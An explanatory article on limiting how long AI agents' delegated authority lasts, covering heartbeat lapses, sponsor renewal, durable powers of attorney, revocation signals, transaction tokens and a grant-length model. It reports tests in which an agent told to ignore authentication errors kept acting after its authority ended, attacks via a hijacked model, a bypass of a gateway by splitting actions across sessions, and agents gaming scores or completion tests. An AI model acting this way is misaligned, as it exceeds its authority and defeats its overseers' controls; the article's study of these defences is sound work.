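With a maximum age of 30 seconds, an interval of 10 seconds and a clock difference of 1 second, subagents can keep their authority for at most 41 seconds after the parent dies. Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at second 100, the start of epoch 10, and dies immediately. The service accepts that heartbeat through epoch 13, which ends at second 140. If the service's clock is a second slow, it accepts the heartbeat until second 141. If the parent had died at second 109 instead, the subagents would have had only 32 seconds.

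The third algorithm, as printed, rejects heartbeats that are too old but not those with future epoch numbers. A parent can also tell its subagents to shut down by sending a heartbeat with the highest possible epoch number. If the parent signs that message like any other heartbeat, a disobedient subagent could attach it to its requests and never be rejected as out of date. Deochake reports that the tested software does reject future heartbeats, so the error seems to be in the printed algorithm. Anyone building the system from the preprint would need to add the check.

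A coordinator whose own parent has died can still sign heartbeats for the workers below it, so the service has to check the levels above the coordinator too. Deochake says that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the chain. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, under the calculated limit of 20.

### What happened when the parent died

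Deochake also tested the system with five workers that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and called software tools continuously. The settings gave a limit of 20 seconds. After the controlling agent was killed, the workers made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds, then stopped. With ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds, and the tokens still had 3,555 seconds left.

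The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so the figure of 175 reflects how long Deochake kept counting. At that rate, the hour-long tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls. The 48 calls also matter, because any one of them could have deleted something. A chart in the preprint shows zero calls for heartbeats beside the 175, but leaves out the calls that workers made before their last heartbeat expired.

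Deochake reports a 90× improvement over OAuth, comparing a 40-second limit with a one-hour token. The improvement is only 7.5× over a five-minute certificate, which the preprint also considers. A company could get a similar limit by issuing 40-second tokens, but then every subagent would have to keep fetching new ones.

In another test, a worker agent was told to ignore authentication errors and continue with every call. With only its own safety filters to stop it, the agent made 20 calls after its authority had ended. With heartbeats, it still tried to continue, but the services refused all ten attempts. This supports the earlier point that something outside the agent has to enforce a lapse.

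Theft is harder to deal with. A thief who copies a subagent's key and a recent heartbeat can pose as that subagent, but loses access when the heartbeats stop. In Deochake's test, losing access took 13.2 seconds. A thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can make new heartbeats indefinitely, and services will accept them until they receive a message telling them to stop trusting the key. Deochake therefore assumes that the parent keeps this key in protected hardware.

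The 41 seconds also begin only when the parent stops. The *overrun window* is the time between the end of the principal's support and the last action a resource still accepts. It includes any time before the parent stops, such as the time an operator takes to notice a problem, which Deochake excludes from the limit. Heartbeats show only that a parent agent is running, not that any human consents, so they put no limit on the overrun window in the migration.

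Deochake, the preprint's only author, did not check the proofs with proof software, and tested the method on simulated networks and in a sandbox of software tasks. The proofs and tests give good reason to think the method works as designed, but they don't show how it would behave across a large company's real network.

### Lost heartbeats

Lost heartbeats can also stop agents that should have continued. Deochake simulated 100 subagents over 100 epochs, with heartbeats every ten seconds and a maximum age of thirty, and counted how often services refused a legitimate request:

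| Heartbeats lost | Requests wrongly refused | With two delivery routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 5% | 0.07% | 0.00% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.39% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 1.24% | not reported |

Deochake says refusal rates are low because a subagent has to miss four heartbeats in a row before services refuse it. When 10% of heartbeats go missing, the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, far below the simulated 0.15%. When 1% went missing, services still refused some requests, even though no subagent missed more than one heartbeat in a row. The most likely reason is that some subagents missed their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use. If each subagent made one request per epoch, ten of the hundred subagents missing their first heartbeat would account for 0.10% of requests. A parent could avoid most of these refusals by giving each subagent a heartbeat when creating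 it.

The simulation also treats each loss as independent of the others. An outage like the one at AWS would stop all the heartbeats at once, and with these settings every subagent would lose access within about 40 seconds. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical work. Agents can also miss heartbeats because of the network's layout. In a simulation where agents passed heartbeats to one another, about 11% of agents never received any when each agent forwarded to three others. When each forwarded to five, services refused no legitimate requests, even with 10% of messages lost.

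Deochake suggests three remedies and says that they don't weaken safety, but this is true only of sending heartbeats by two routes. The other two lengthen the overrun window. A grace period of three epochs lets subagents continue for another 30 seconds after the parent dies, and so does giving them heartbeats for the next three epochs in advance. Either one raises the 41-second limit to 71 seconds. Advance heartbeats cut wrongful refusals from 0.15% to 0.01% when 10% of heartbeats went missing. A company could cancel them early by replacing the parent's key, but the services would have to be notified of the change.

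Deochake accepts some wrongful refusals because a rogue agent can do irreversible harm. This reason is more persuasive for deleting the old database than for copying records.

### Renewal by a human sponsor

Deochake's arithmetic doesn't require a ten-second interval. If the owner signed a heartbeat each day and services accepted it until the end of the following day, the agents would lose their authority within two days of the owner's last heartbeat. Deochake doesn't propose this, but some products already prompt a person to renew an agent's access, at much longer intervals.

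Companies use Microsoft Entra to control who can reach their files and software, and Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. Microsoft requires every agent identity to have at least one *sponsor*, a person from the business side who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep the agent. A separate role, the agent's *owner*, looks after its settings and credentials. In Microsoft's terms, the project owner in the migration would be a sponsor.

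An administrator can bundle an agent's permissions into an *access package*. According to Microsoft, the package's policy sets who may request it, who must approve it, when the access expires and whether anyone may extend it. As the expiry date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access on that date. An extension can also require a new round of approval, in which Microsoft says approvers confirm again that the access is appropriate. In that case, the owner who wrote a script to renew the migration agent's grant every other night would still need a second person's approval.

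Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* says that expiry forces people to justify access again periodically and ends the access of an agent that an attacker has taken over. It also warns that permissions assigned directly, outside a package, do not expire. Some access, including roles on SharePoint Online sites, can't go into an agent's package. An agent could therefore still have other access after its package lapses.

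If a sponsor leaves the organization, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, documentation for the version of its cloud offered in China. If the project owner had lost their job on day three, their manager would have become the agent's sponsor and could have asked for more time. If the owner had been ill or on a flight, this rule would not have brought in the manager, and the access would have ended on its date. The transfer makes useful work less likely to stop for lack of a sponsor, but it may leave the decision to a manager who knows little about the agent.

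Cyber Daily suggests that five days before a lease ends, the person responsible for deciding on renewal should say whether the original purpose still holds and whether the agent needs every permission it has. They would also report any exceptions or human interventions, and say what would happen to the business if the agent acted wrongly the next day. Cyber Daily recommends starting with three agents on 30-day leases and counting the permissions removed at renewal, the connections no longer needed and the agents nobody can justify keeping. It gives no such counts from companies that have tried this.

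## The case for authority that lasts until it is revoked

Renewal by a person works only if that person is available when the term ends. Supporters of authority that lasts until revoked object that people are often unavailable just when they most need an agent. Suppose a man who lives alone has an agent that pays his rent and health insurance, and he renews its authority every Sunday. He has a stroke on a Tuesday and can't use a phone for six weeks. The agent's authority lapses that Sunday, and it stops paying. It would have kept paying if its authority had lasted until he revoked it.

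They also object that expiry stops good work along with bad. One subagent in the migration might be monitoring the new servers for intruders. When the owner's grant lapses at the end of day four, that subagent loses access along with the ones copying records, leaving the servers unmonitored. Expired leases did similar harm in the AWS outage. A column in SC Media, a security news outlet, raises the same problem with employees who leave. An agent they created may support a critical business process, so shutting down all of their agents may not be the safest choice.

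Once stop orders work reliably, a short term on an agent's authority adds little safety and still interrupts good work. This is a better argument for authority that lasts until it is revoked than the speed of stop orders. When someone decides that a particular agent should stop, a stop order can take effect in minutes, while a two-day term can leave the agent running for two days, but a principal can also revoke authority early when it has a term.

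### Durable powers of attorney

American law has already dealt with cases like that of the man in the hospital, though with human agents. A power of attorney is a document that authorizes one person to act for another, for example by paying bills or selling a house. Under the older common law, the agent's authority ended when the person who granted it became unable to manage their own affairs. *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (Hook and Johnson, 2009) points out that this made the document of little use for looking after someone who had become incapacitated. The main alternative was guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to take over, which can be slow and expensive.

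In 1954 Virginia became the first state to let a power of attorney survive the principal's incapacity, if the document expressly said so. Such powers are called *durable*. Other states followed, especially after model laws of 1969 and 1979. Whitton (2007), in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship*, writes that their promoters first intended them for people with too little property to justify a trust or a guardianship, but that wealthy people now use them too.

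Under those laws, a principal who wanted a durable power still had to ask for it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of state-appointed lawyers that drafts laws for states to adopt, reversed that default in its *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). The Act makes a power durable unless it expressly says that incapacity ends it. The Act also provides that the passage of time alone doesn't end an agent's authority, and the official comment explains that a power does not become "stale". A power still ends when the principal dies or revokes it, when its purpose is accomplished, or on any end date it contains.

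NCCUSL explains the reversal briefly, by assuming that most principals want durability as a hedge against guardianship. This seems to be a judgement rather than a survey result. The drafters had 371 replies to a national survey, but durability by default isn't among the eleven points they list as having the agreement of more than 70% of respondents. There is still a good argument for it. A principal who wants the power to end on incapacity can write that in. Under the old default, a principal who forgot to ask for durability would lose the power just when they could no longer correct the mistake.

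Some principals go further and sign a *springing* power, which starts only when they become incapacitated. The principal's silence, which would end the agent's authority under a lapsing grant, then starts it. In a 2002 survey that NCCUSL cites, 23% of lawyers reported that their clients preferred springing powers, and 61% reported that their clients preferred immediate ones. The Act's definition of incapacity is wider than illness and includes people who are missing, detained, or outside the United States and unable to return. An owner who vanished on day three of the migration could fit that definition.

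### Why the precedent is weaker for AI agents

The Act doesn't apply to the migration. It defines the principal as an individual, which excludes the company, and the agent as a person or a legal entity, which excludes the software. It can still serve as an analogy, but a human agent has obligations that an AI agent doesn't. NCCUSL expected human agents to act when nobody could monitor them, so it imposed duties that the principal can't waive. Agents must act in good faith, stay within the authority granted, and follow the principal's reasonable expectations where they know them. An agent who breaks the rules must restore the value of the principal's property.

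The Act also lets many people ask a court to review what the agent has done. They include the principal's spouse, parents, descendants and likely heirs, a caregiver, a government agency responsible for the principal's welfare, and anyone the agent has asked to accept the document. NCCUSL comments that such a petition may often be the only way to detect and stop the abuse of an incapacitated principal.

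Durable powers lead to some abuse even when courts can intervene, and victims can lose their homes and life savings. Whitton's first lesson from three decades of experience is that a power of attorney protects people only as far as the agent is trustworthy. In one survey she cites, 62% of lawyers thought misuse occurred in no more than 1% of the cases they knew about. But the true rate could be much higher, because victims often don't report misuse and there is no national count.

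An AI agent has no property from which to repay a loss. The SC Media column argues that because agents can't be held accountable for their decisions, every agent needs a human owner who can. That doesn't help much when the owner has disappeared. A company could copy the Act's list of petitioners by naming several people from different departments, each of whom may stop the agent without the owner's consent. The man who had the stroke could give his sister the same power.

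A lapse is also harder to fix when the person who granted the authority is incapacitated. The alternative to a durable power of attorney may then be a court case, because nobody else can grant a new one. In the migration, the owner's manager could authorize the agent again within an hour of learning that it had stopped. The precedent is therefore a much weaker argument for lasting authority at a company with other staff who can renew it than for the man in the hospital.

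Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), a power of attorney is durable by default only if the principal executes it in one of two ways set out in the statute. The long-lived keys that many AI agents use involve no such formality.

### Revocation by signal

A stop order can be slow to take effect because many services rely on the permissions and end time in a program's signed *access token*. They check the signature and the time, but not whether the issuer has changed anything since. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) gives the example of an administrator who suspects an attack, disables a user's account and revokes the user's *refresh tokens*, which programs use to obtain new access tokens. Any access token the attacker already holds still works until it expires. Revocation in such a system only prevents the next renewal, so how quickly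 it takes effect depends on how long access tokens last.

The obvious remedy is to shorten the term. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company tried shorter token lifetimes, which it calls a "blunt object", and found that they made its services less pleasant and less reliable without eliminating the risk. It gives no figures. Microsoft then chose to have the issuer tell services directly when something changes, using a method based on a standard from OpenID, a body that sets standards for logging in. The process has six steps:

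1. A program logs in to Entra and receives an access token for a service such as Exchange Online, which handles email.
2. Something happens that should end the access. An administrator may revoke the user's session or disable the account, the user's password may change, or Entra may detect a high risk that somebody has taken the account over.
3. Entra sends a notice of the event to the services that subscribe to such notices.
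4. The program presents its token, which has not yet expired. The service checks the token as before, and also checks whether it has received a notice about that user.
5. The service finds the notice, refuses the request, and tells the program that its token is no longer good.
6. The program goes back to Entra, which reconsiders whether to allow access and asks the user to log in again.

Microsoft aims for services to respond almost at once, but warns that a notice can take up to 15 minutes to spread. Because it no longer relies on expiry to end access quickly, it lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour. It claims this makes applications more stable without weakening security. In its documentation for Power Platform, a set of tools for building business software, Microsoft adds that services are more resilient when programs refresh their tokens less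 often.

An administrator who disables an account by mistake can also undo it fairly quickly. Microsoft expects SharePoint and Teams to recognize the account as enabled about 15 minutes after it is turned back on, and Exchange after 35 to 40 minutes.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer tokens aren't necessarily good, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose an administrator revokes access just after Entra has issued a token. If the notice reaches the service, the access ends within 15 minutes. If the notice never arrives, it can last for the full 28 hours, or 1,680 minutes. With an ordinary token and no notices, it lasts up to 60 minutes. If p is the chance that the notice fails to arrive, the two arrangements leave the same average exposure when

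15(1 − p) + 1,680p = 60

which gives p ≈ 0.027. The long token is therefore safer on average only if fewer than about one notice in 37 goes missing. (This takes the longest delay in each case.) A well-run company can probably do better than that inside its own network, but it may not when its agents use services that belong to other companies.

Microsoft seems to recognize the risk, since by default it still gives one-hour tokens to programs that can't take part in these exchanges and to sessions in which services can't enforce the company's rules about location. The system doesn't support guest accounts, and a change to a user's group membership may not take effect for up to a day. The notices also concern users' accounts, not whether a particular piece of work should continue.

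A token's lifetime hardly matters if nobody revokes the access. Whether a token lasts one hour or 28, Entra automatically replaces it when it expires, as long as the account remains in good standing. The user's account lasts until it is revoked, even though each token is short-lived.

### Letting software revoke

Software can revoke an agent's authority when no person is available to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would let an agent keep its access only while it meets certain measures of trustworthiness. One of these is a reputation score based on a verifiable record of the agent's past work. If the score dropped suddenly, or a monitoring system flagged suspicious behaviour, software would immediately invalidate the agent's tokens and those of every agent to which it had passed authority.

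Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, if a human agent is married to the principal, the agent's authority normally ends when either of them files for divorce. Nobody has to show that the agent has done anything wrong or send a separate stop order.

Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only when the agent needs it and, where appropriate, only with a human's approval. An agent might have standing permission to copy the old database, but it would need separate permission to delete it.

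They also acknowledge that an agent could raise its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A false alarm would be disruptive too, because it would stop a whole chain of agents at once. But for an absent principal, the main weakness is that the score reflects only the agent's conduct. In the migration, the agent may copy every record correctly and delete the old database on schedule. Its score would stay high, even though it should have stopped because of a lawsuit it had never heard of.

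Events in the principal's life can also trigger revocation. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which an agent proves its identity with keys held in secure hardware. The software that manages the keys subscribes to OpenID's Shared Signals, which carry notices like those Entra sends. When the company's login system revokes access, the software destroys the corresponding keys.

This would handle one of the three explanations for the owner's silence. If the owner had lost their job on day three, the company would normally have closed their account, which could have ended the agent's authority the same day, well before a two-day grant ran out. If the owner was ill or on a flight, no system would have recorded anything unusual, and the agent would have carried on to day eleven. Even if the owner had lost their job, stopping the agent automatically might be a mistake, since the company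 may still want its migration finished. SC Media's column proposes that the company decide whether to retire each agent, reassign it or let it continue, but somebody can only make that decision if they know the agent exists.

### Revoking one delegation and keeping the rest

Revocation can also be more selective than either of these automatic stops, which matters when several agents depend on the same specialist. Suppose the migration's controlling agent and a separate billing agent have each authorized the same database agent, which has started a helper of its own. If the company cancels the migration and stops both the database agent and its helper, the invoices stop as well.

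Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents ought to lose their authority in such cases. They treat each delegation as an arrow from one agent to another. An agent has authority if it can trace at least one unbroken path of arrows back to a source that everyone trusts. If somebody withdraws the delegation e from a network G, the agents that should lose their authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

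Here reach(G) is the set of agents with at least one such path, and the backslash means "leaving out". The formula gives the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. The database agent and its helper keep their authority because they still have a path through the billing agent. The company would need to calculate this separately for each permission. Otherwise the database agent could keep its permission to delete records because of the billing agent's delegation, which might cover only reading invoices.

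Liu and colleagues tested the idea on LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had authority from more than one other agent. VERA kept the shared agent running in all 320 cases where cutting off the whole branch would have stopped it despite its remaining authority from elsewhere. On one family of artificial networks with 100 to 2,000 agents, cutting off the branch wrongly stopped an average of 6 to 80 agents, depending on the network's size and density. Liu and colleagues present these networks as stress tests and make no claim about how common the problem is in practice.

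The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the database agent passes work to an agent at another company but the first company revokes authority only in its own records, the outside agent keeps working. Eight of the 25 combinations involved agents shared across organizations in this way.

Software can also give the wrong result when two withdrawals happen together. Suppose the company cancels both the migration and the billing work. Neither cancellation alone cuts off the database agent, because each leaves the other path in place. Software that works out the two results separately and then combines them will not stop the database agent, even though that agent no longer has any authority. The software has to remove both arrows first and then check which agents still have a path.

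Under VERA's rule, any one path is enough to authorize an agent, so an organization that requires approval from two departments would need a different formula. More importantly, VERA determines whom a stop order should reach but relies on another system to deliver it.

### When the order doesn't arrive

The strongest practical objection is that a revocation may not reach the service. Deochake argues that the usual methods of revocation all rely on a connection between the service and a central authority. That connection can fail because the central authority is down, the service has sent it too many queries, or traffic between distant regions has slowed. Revocation is then not guaranteed, and an agent's access may end only when its token expires.

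A service that has received no revocation notice can't tell whether nobody has revoked the grant or the notice failed to arrive. It could refuse requests after, say, ten minutes without contact from the issuer. That would restore a guaranteed limit on how long an agent can use revoked authority, but the ten minutes would then work like the term of a lease. Liu and colleagues also leave it to the delivery system to set this limit.

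So even a grant meant to last until revoked needs something that expires if the principal wants to be sure that a stop order will work. But only the service's confirmation that nobody has revoked the grant has to expire, and a machine can renew that every few minutes without the principal's help. With this protection, the man in the hospital could still have his rent paid, and his sister's stop order would take effect within ten minutes even if the connection failed.

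The order may also need to reach people outside the system. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, if a human agent's authority has ended but neither the agent nor the other party knows it, a deal they make in good faith still binds the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* finds a similar problem for AI agents under common law. Revocation ends the agent's actual authority, but a principal who has presented the agent as authorized remains bound to third parties who don't know about the revocation. An AI agent may deal with too many third parties, too quickly, for ordinary notice to reach them in time. The paper proposes sending each revocation to software at every counterparty, and the software would then refuse to complete the transaction.

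That would work only with counterparties that had installed the software. An end date has an advantage with the others if the agent shows them its grant. A supplier who saw on day two that the agent's authority expires at the end of day four doesn't need to be told on day five that it has ended.

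## The case for ending authority with the task rather than on a date

An owner who sets an end date on day one of the migration has to estimate how long the work will take. If the grant runs until day eleven, an agent that finishes on day eight can still reach the customer records for three days after it stops needing them, and an agent that needs until day fourteen loses access before it finishes. Supporters of task-based authority would therefore end the grant when the migration ends.

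An agent's authority can outlast its task even when the term is short. Suppose a finance director has an agent gather confidential figures for a presentation to the board. The board approves the presentation at 2:00 PM, which ends the job, but at 2:05 the agent is still reading files. Its credential hasn't expired, its permissions cover those files and nobody has revoked them, so it passes every check. Even if its credentials lasted only five minutes, the login system would keep replacing them, because it receives no signal when the board votes.

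Bucci, Caballero and Karp call this *ghost execution* in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which works on digital identity standards. They trace the problem to services that check credentials but have no record of whether the mission is still going on. They argue that a grant should end when its justification ends, regardless of how long it was meant to last, but they still want grants to have a finite term as a practical limit on how long anyone can use a stale one.

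### Authorization decay

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, uses the broader term *authorization decay* for authority that was once valid but has become stale, excessive or ambiguous. Authority can decay when the task is finished, but also when the user changes the instructions, the data becomes more sensitive, or something corrupts the information the agent is working from. In the migration, the old records were disposable on day one, but by day three the lawsuit had made them more sensitive because they were now evidence. The agent still had permission to delete them.

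The review lists several limits that could end authority closer to the right moment:

- An *invocation-bound credential* covers one particular request, such as deleting the old database.
- A *maximum-use limit* caps how often the agent may do something, such as creating twenty servers.
- A *task envelope* is a record of what the agent may do for one task, to which objects and for which recipients. It also sets a time window and limits how far the agent may pass its authority on.
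- *Event-triggered revocation* ends the authority when something happens. The review's triggers include completion of the task, cancellation of the workflow, a change of model and signs that somebody has tampered with the agent's input.

A service that applied these limits would have to check how many times the agent had used the permission and how far the work had got, as well as the date. A request that was acceptable as the first step of a job may not be acceptable as the fiftieth, after the work has passed through several agents.

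Someone also has to turn the user's request into limits that software can check. The review describes PAuth, a system that derives a task's permissions from the user's words. But those words may be ambiguous, and an attacker who manipulates the prompt might obtain broader permissions than the user intended.

### Tokens for a single transaction

The idea is furthest along for tasks that take seconds. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a draft standard for tokens that each belong to one transaction. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, use the example of a customer who buys 100 Microsoft shares. The order passes through several programs inside the broker's systems:

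1. The customer's app sends the order with an ordinary access token.
2. The program that receives it passes the token and the details of the order to a token service.
3. The token service issues a signed transaction token. This contains a unique transaction number, the customer's identity, the purpose, the details of the order and an expiry time.
4. Each program that handles the order checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token belongs to this broker's systems. It then passes the token on unchanged.

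Someone who stole the access token might be able to place any trade the customer could. The transaction token covers only this purchase, and changing 100 shares to 10,000 would invalidate its signature.

However, the token outlasts the purchase. The one in the example lasts six minutes, so if the purchase takes two seconds, somebody who has copied the token could submit the same order again during the rest of that time. A program can prevent this by storing each transaction number until its token expires and refusing any repeats. Tulshibagwale and colleagues consider this very strong protection but warn that it isn't always feasible, for example when several copies of the program run side by side and share no memory. The draft therefore requires every token to expire, normally within minutes.

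The IETF has changed its mind about whether that expiry can come after the expiry of the customer's original access token. Suppose the access token expires at 3:00 and the customer places the order at 2:59. Under the IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2024), the transaction token could not outlive the access token, so an order still in progress at 3:00 would fail. The IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2025) let the transaction token last longer and called this "not a security risk", because the token was short-lived and covered one specific transaction. The July 2026 version by Tulshibagwale and colleagues still allows this but no longer calls it safe. It asks the token service to assess whether these limits are enough protection. In every version, an expired access token can't start a new transaction.

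This is a sensible compromise between a date and a task, because the overrun is a few minutes and the order is already fixed. But it doesn't solve the migration problem. The draft doesn't provide a longer-lasting token for long-running jobs, so each request to copy records would be a separate transaction. The agent could keep starting new transactions for weeks, even if each token were narrow and short-lived.

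*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual proposal that builds on the IETF draft, adds a record of the agents involved. When one agent passes work to another program, it gets a replacement token that names it as the current agent and adds one to a count of agents in the chain. The user's identity and the transaction number stay the same. A service could then refuse requests that have passed through too many agents. But the proposal also allows agents to start work on a schedule, with no user present, and the token then typically names the agent itself as the party the transaction is for. As with AgentBound's credentials for nightly runs, agents could keep getting these tokens after the last person who wanted the work had left.

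The IETF draft also allows a replacement token to last longer than the one it replaces, as long as the old one hasn't expired. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend limiting how often a service issues such replacements, since otherwise a token for one transaction could keep being renewed like any other token.

### Limits that depend on what the agent has done

Longer tasks need a record of what the agent has already done. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a gateway between an agent and its tools that keeps such a record for each session. At the start of the session, the gateway sets six limits that the agent can't change. These limit how many times agents may pass the authority on, the total potential damage, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations of different domains, and the cost of computing.

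The ceiling on potential damage shows how authority can run down with use. The company gives each resource r a rating, blast(r), from 0 to 1. The resources that an agent can still reach are those within its permissions for which

blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed

β_max is the ceiling and β_consumed is how much of it the agent, and any agents above it in the chain, have already used. Suppose the migration has a ceiling of 0.8 and the old database has a rating of 0.6. The agent could delete the database at the start. After it has used 0.3 on other work, only 0.5 remains and the gateway refuses. The result depends heavily on the ratings, which somebody has to choose before the agent starts.

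Muruaga's gateway also forbids certain combinations of actions. An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and to send outside email, but once it has done one in a session, the gateway can refuse the other. Most permission systems would check each request separately and allow both.

To test the gateway, Muruaga assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the model. The test software inserted the attacker's request just after the agent's first legitimate request, for 609 pairs of tasks and attacks in four simulated settings. Without the gateway, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the setting, and with it none did. With the gateway, the success rate also fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered things such as calendar entries or scheduled payments.

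These results depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In a separate set of 544 data-theft cases, the complete list blocked every attack, but removing one pair of actions from it let 39.9% succeed. The gateway also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve high-impact actions and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused all such actions.

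The tests are good evidence that a record of past actions can stop an agent misusing its authority during a task, but they don't address when the task is over. None of the six ceilings is a time limit, so an agent that stops work on day three could still have the same allowance on day three hundred if its session stayed open. The record also covers only one session. Muruaga found that an attacker could get past the forbidden combinations by splitting them between two sessions, and lists this as a known limitation. Somebody therefore has to decide when a session should end, which for a long job is much the same as deciding when the task is over.

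The company could deal with the idle agent by ending any grant that goes unused for fourteen days. If the migration finished on day eight and the agent made no more requests, its access would end on day twenty-two without anyone having to declare the work complete. But an agent that checked the old database for new records every night would keep its access, since each check would count as use. The company could instead count only the owner's activity, such as reading reports or answering questions. The nightly checks would then end when the owner's inactivity caused the grant to lapse, but the limit would no longer be based on the task.

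### Payment mandates

Payments are a promising case for task-based authority because a purchase has a clear end. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases made by agents and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Version 0.2 added purchases made while the user is absent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two linked mandates, one for what the agent is buying and one for the payment.

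Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says each mandate has two stages. An *open* mandate records the user's goals and limits, such as a budget and the allowed payment methods. A *closed* mandate authorizes a specific amount for one finalized checkout.

Suppose a user signs an open mandate for a winter coat, with a $200 budget, and a week later the agent finds one for $150. As the payments company Eco describes the process, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and doesn't need to go back to the user. It presents the user's open mandate alongside them, and the parties that verify the purchase check it against every limit the user set.

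The closed mandate fits the task almost perfectly because it can't be used for any other purchase. The open mandate is harder to end. After buying the $150 coat, the agent still holds a document signed by the user with a $200 limit. A second shop that looked only at that document could accept another $150 order. To refuse it, the shop would have to know what the agent had already spent elsewhere. FARIGATE, a product that checks agents' mandates, records AP2's limits on total budget and repeated payments, but its documentation lists enforcing them at the gate as future work.

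Eco reports that the AP2 specification also recommends giving open mandates an expiry date, which should be the earliest that still lets the agent finish. That might be a few weeks for the coat, but there is no such date for the man who had a stroke, because his agent pays his rent every month.

### Who decides that the task is finished

A shop can see when a purchase is complete, but nobody can tell as clearly when the migration is complete, and each possible judge has a weakness. If the agent decides, it controls when its own authority ends. Muruaga's design treats everything a model writes as data and never as authorization, so it would treat the agent's report that the work is finished, or not yet finished, the same way.

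If the owner has to decide when the task is done and stops replying, the authority may never end. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act also ends a power of attorney once its purpose is accomplished, but that rule is backed by human agents' legal duties and by the courts.

The company could instead have software test whether the task is finished, and end the agent's access once the new system holds every record and has served customers for a full day. One corrupted record could then keep the access open indefinitely. The test could also pass too soon if it counted records without checking their contents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites research on AI agents that satisfy the measured objective while defeating the intended one, and an agent could pass a completion test the same way.

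Some tasks, such as monitoring the new servers for intruders or paying the rent, have no end to detect. The company could divide such work into pieces, making each month's rent a separate task with its own authority, but something would then have to authorize each new task. If a program did that, the authority would again be renewed automatically.

Even when a task has a clear end, a completion notice can get lost just as a stop order can. If the migration finished on day eight and the notice never reached the old database, the agent would keep its access.

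Single-use permissions avoid this problem when the system that carries out the action also records the use. Muruaga's gateway updates the agent's budget before each action runs, so no separate message has to arrive afterwards. A single-use permission would suit deleting the old database, which happens once and in one place, but not reading it, which the agent needs to do thousands of times before it no longer needs access.

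### Why a time limit remains

These problems explain why proposals based on tasks so often include a date as well. Transaction tokens must expire because programs can't always detect a second use. The task envelope has a time window, and the approvals in Muruaga's design can expire unused. A date that is only a backstop can also be later. If the owner chose day twenty, the agent's access would normally end with the completion notice on day eight. If the notice got lost, access would end on day twenty instead of continuing indefinitely. If the date were the only thing ending access, it would need to be much closer to day eight and would be more likely to interrupt the work.

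When a task has no end, an expiry date can still stop something the principal needs. Bucci and colleagues think a system should normally refuse a request when it can't confirm the agent's authority. They accept exceptions for emergencies, for safety-critical systems and for cases where refusing would do more harm than continuing, if someone has explicitly designed and justified the exception. Paying the man's rent and monitoring the servers could both qualify.

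A generous backstop does not solve the problem of an owner who has gone silent, however. The agent would still delete the old database on day eleven, because the deletion is part of the task and the backstop is nine days away. Bucci and colleagues want services to check, at the moment of action, whether the person behind the grant can still authorize, redirect or revoke what the agent is doing. They call this *subject agency state* and say that no current standard specifies how to check it. In the migration, that information would have to come from the owner or somebody who had recently been in touch with them, and it would soon go out of date. Supplying it again would be a form of renewal. The company could require this renewal only for the deletion and let the permission to copy records last until the copying was done.

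## How long a grant should last

The migration's owner renewed the agent's permission two days at a time, but the two-day term was arbitrary. A longer term leaves a mistaken grant in force for longer, while a shorter one takes more of the owner's time and creates more chances to miss a renewal. The simple algebraic model below uses invented figures to illustrate roughly how to balance these drawbacks.

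### A square-root rule

If each renewal takes c dollars' worth of the owner's time and a grant lasts T hours, renewals cost c/T dollars an hour.

Suppose also that the grant goes wrong λ times an hour on average. This means that something changes, such as the arrival of the lawsuit, and the owner would no longer want the agent to continue. From then on, the agent does h dollars' worth of harm an hour until the next renewal is due, when the owner notices the change and lets the grant lapse. The change is equally likely to come at any point in the term, so the harm lasts half a term on average. The total cost per hour is therefore

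c/T + λhT/2

This is lowest when its derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives the best term:

T* = √(2c/(λh))

If a renewal costs $5, the grant goes wrong once in 500 hours, and the agent then does $200 of harm an hour, the best length, T*, is √(10/0.4), or 5 hours. At that length, renewals and harm each cost $1 an hour. With the owner's two-day terms, renewals would cost about 10 cents an hour, but harm would average $9.60 an hour.

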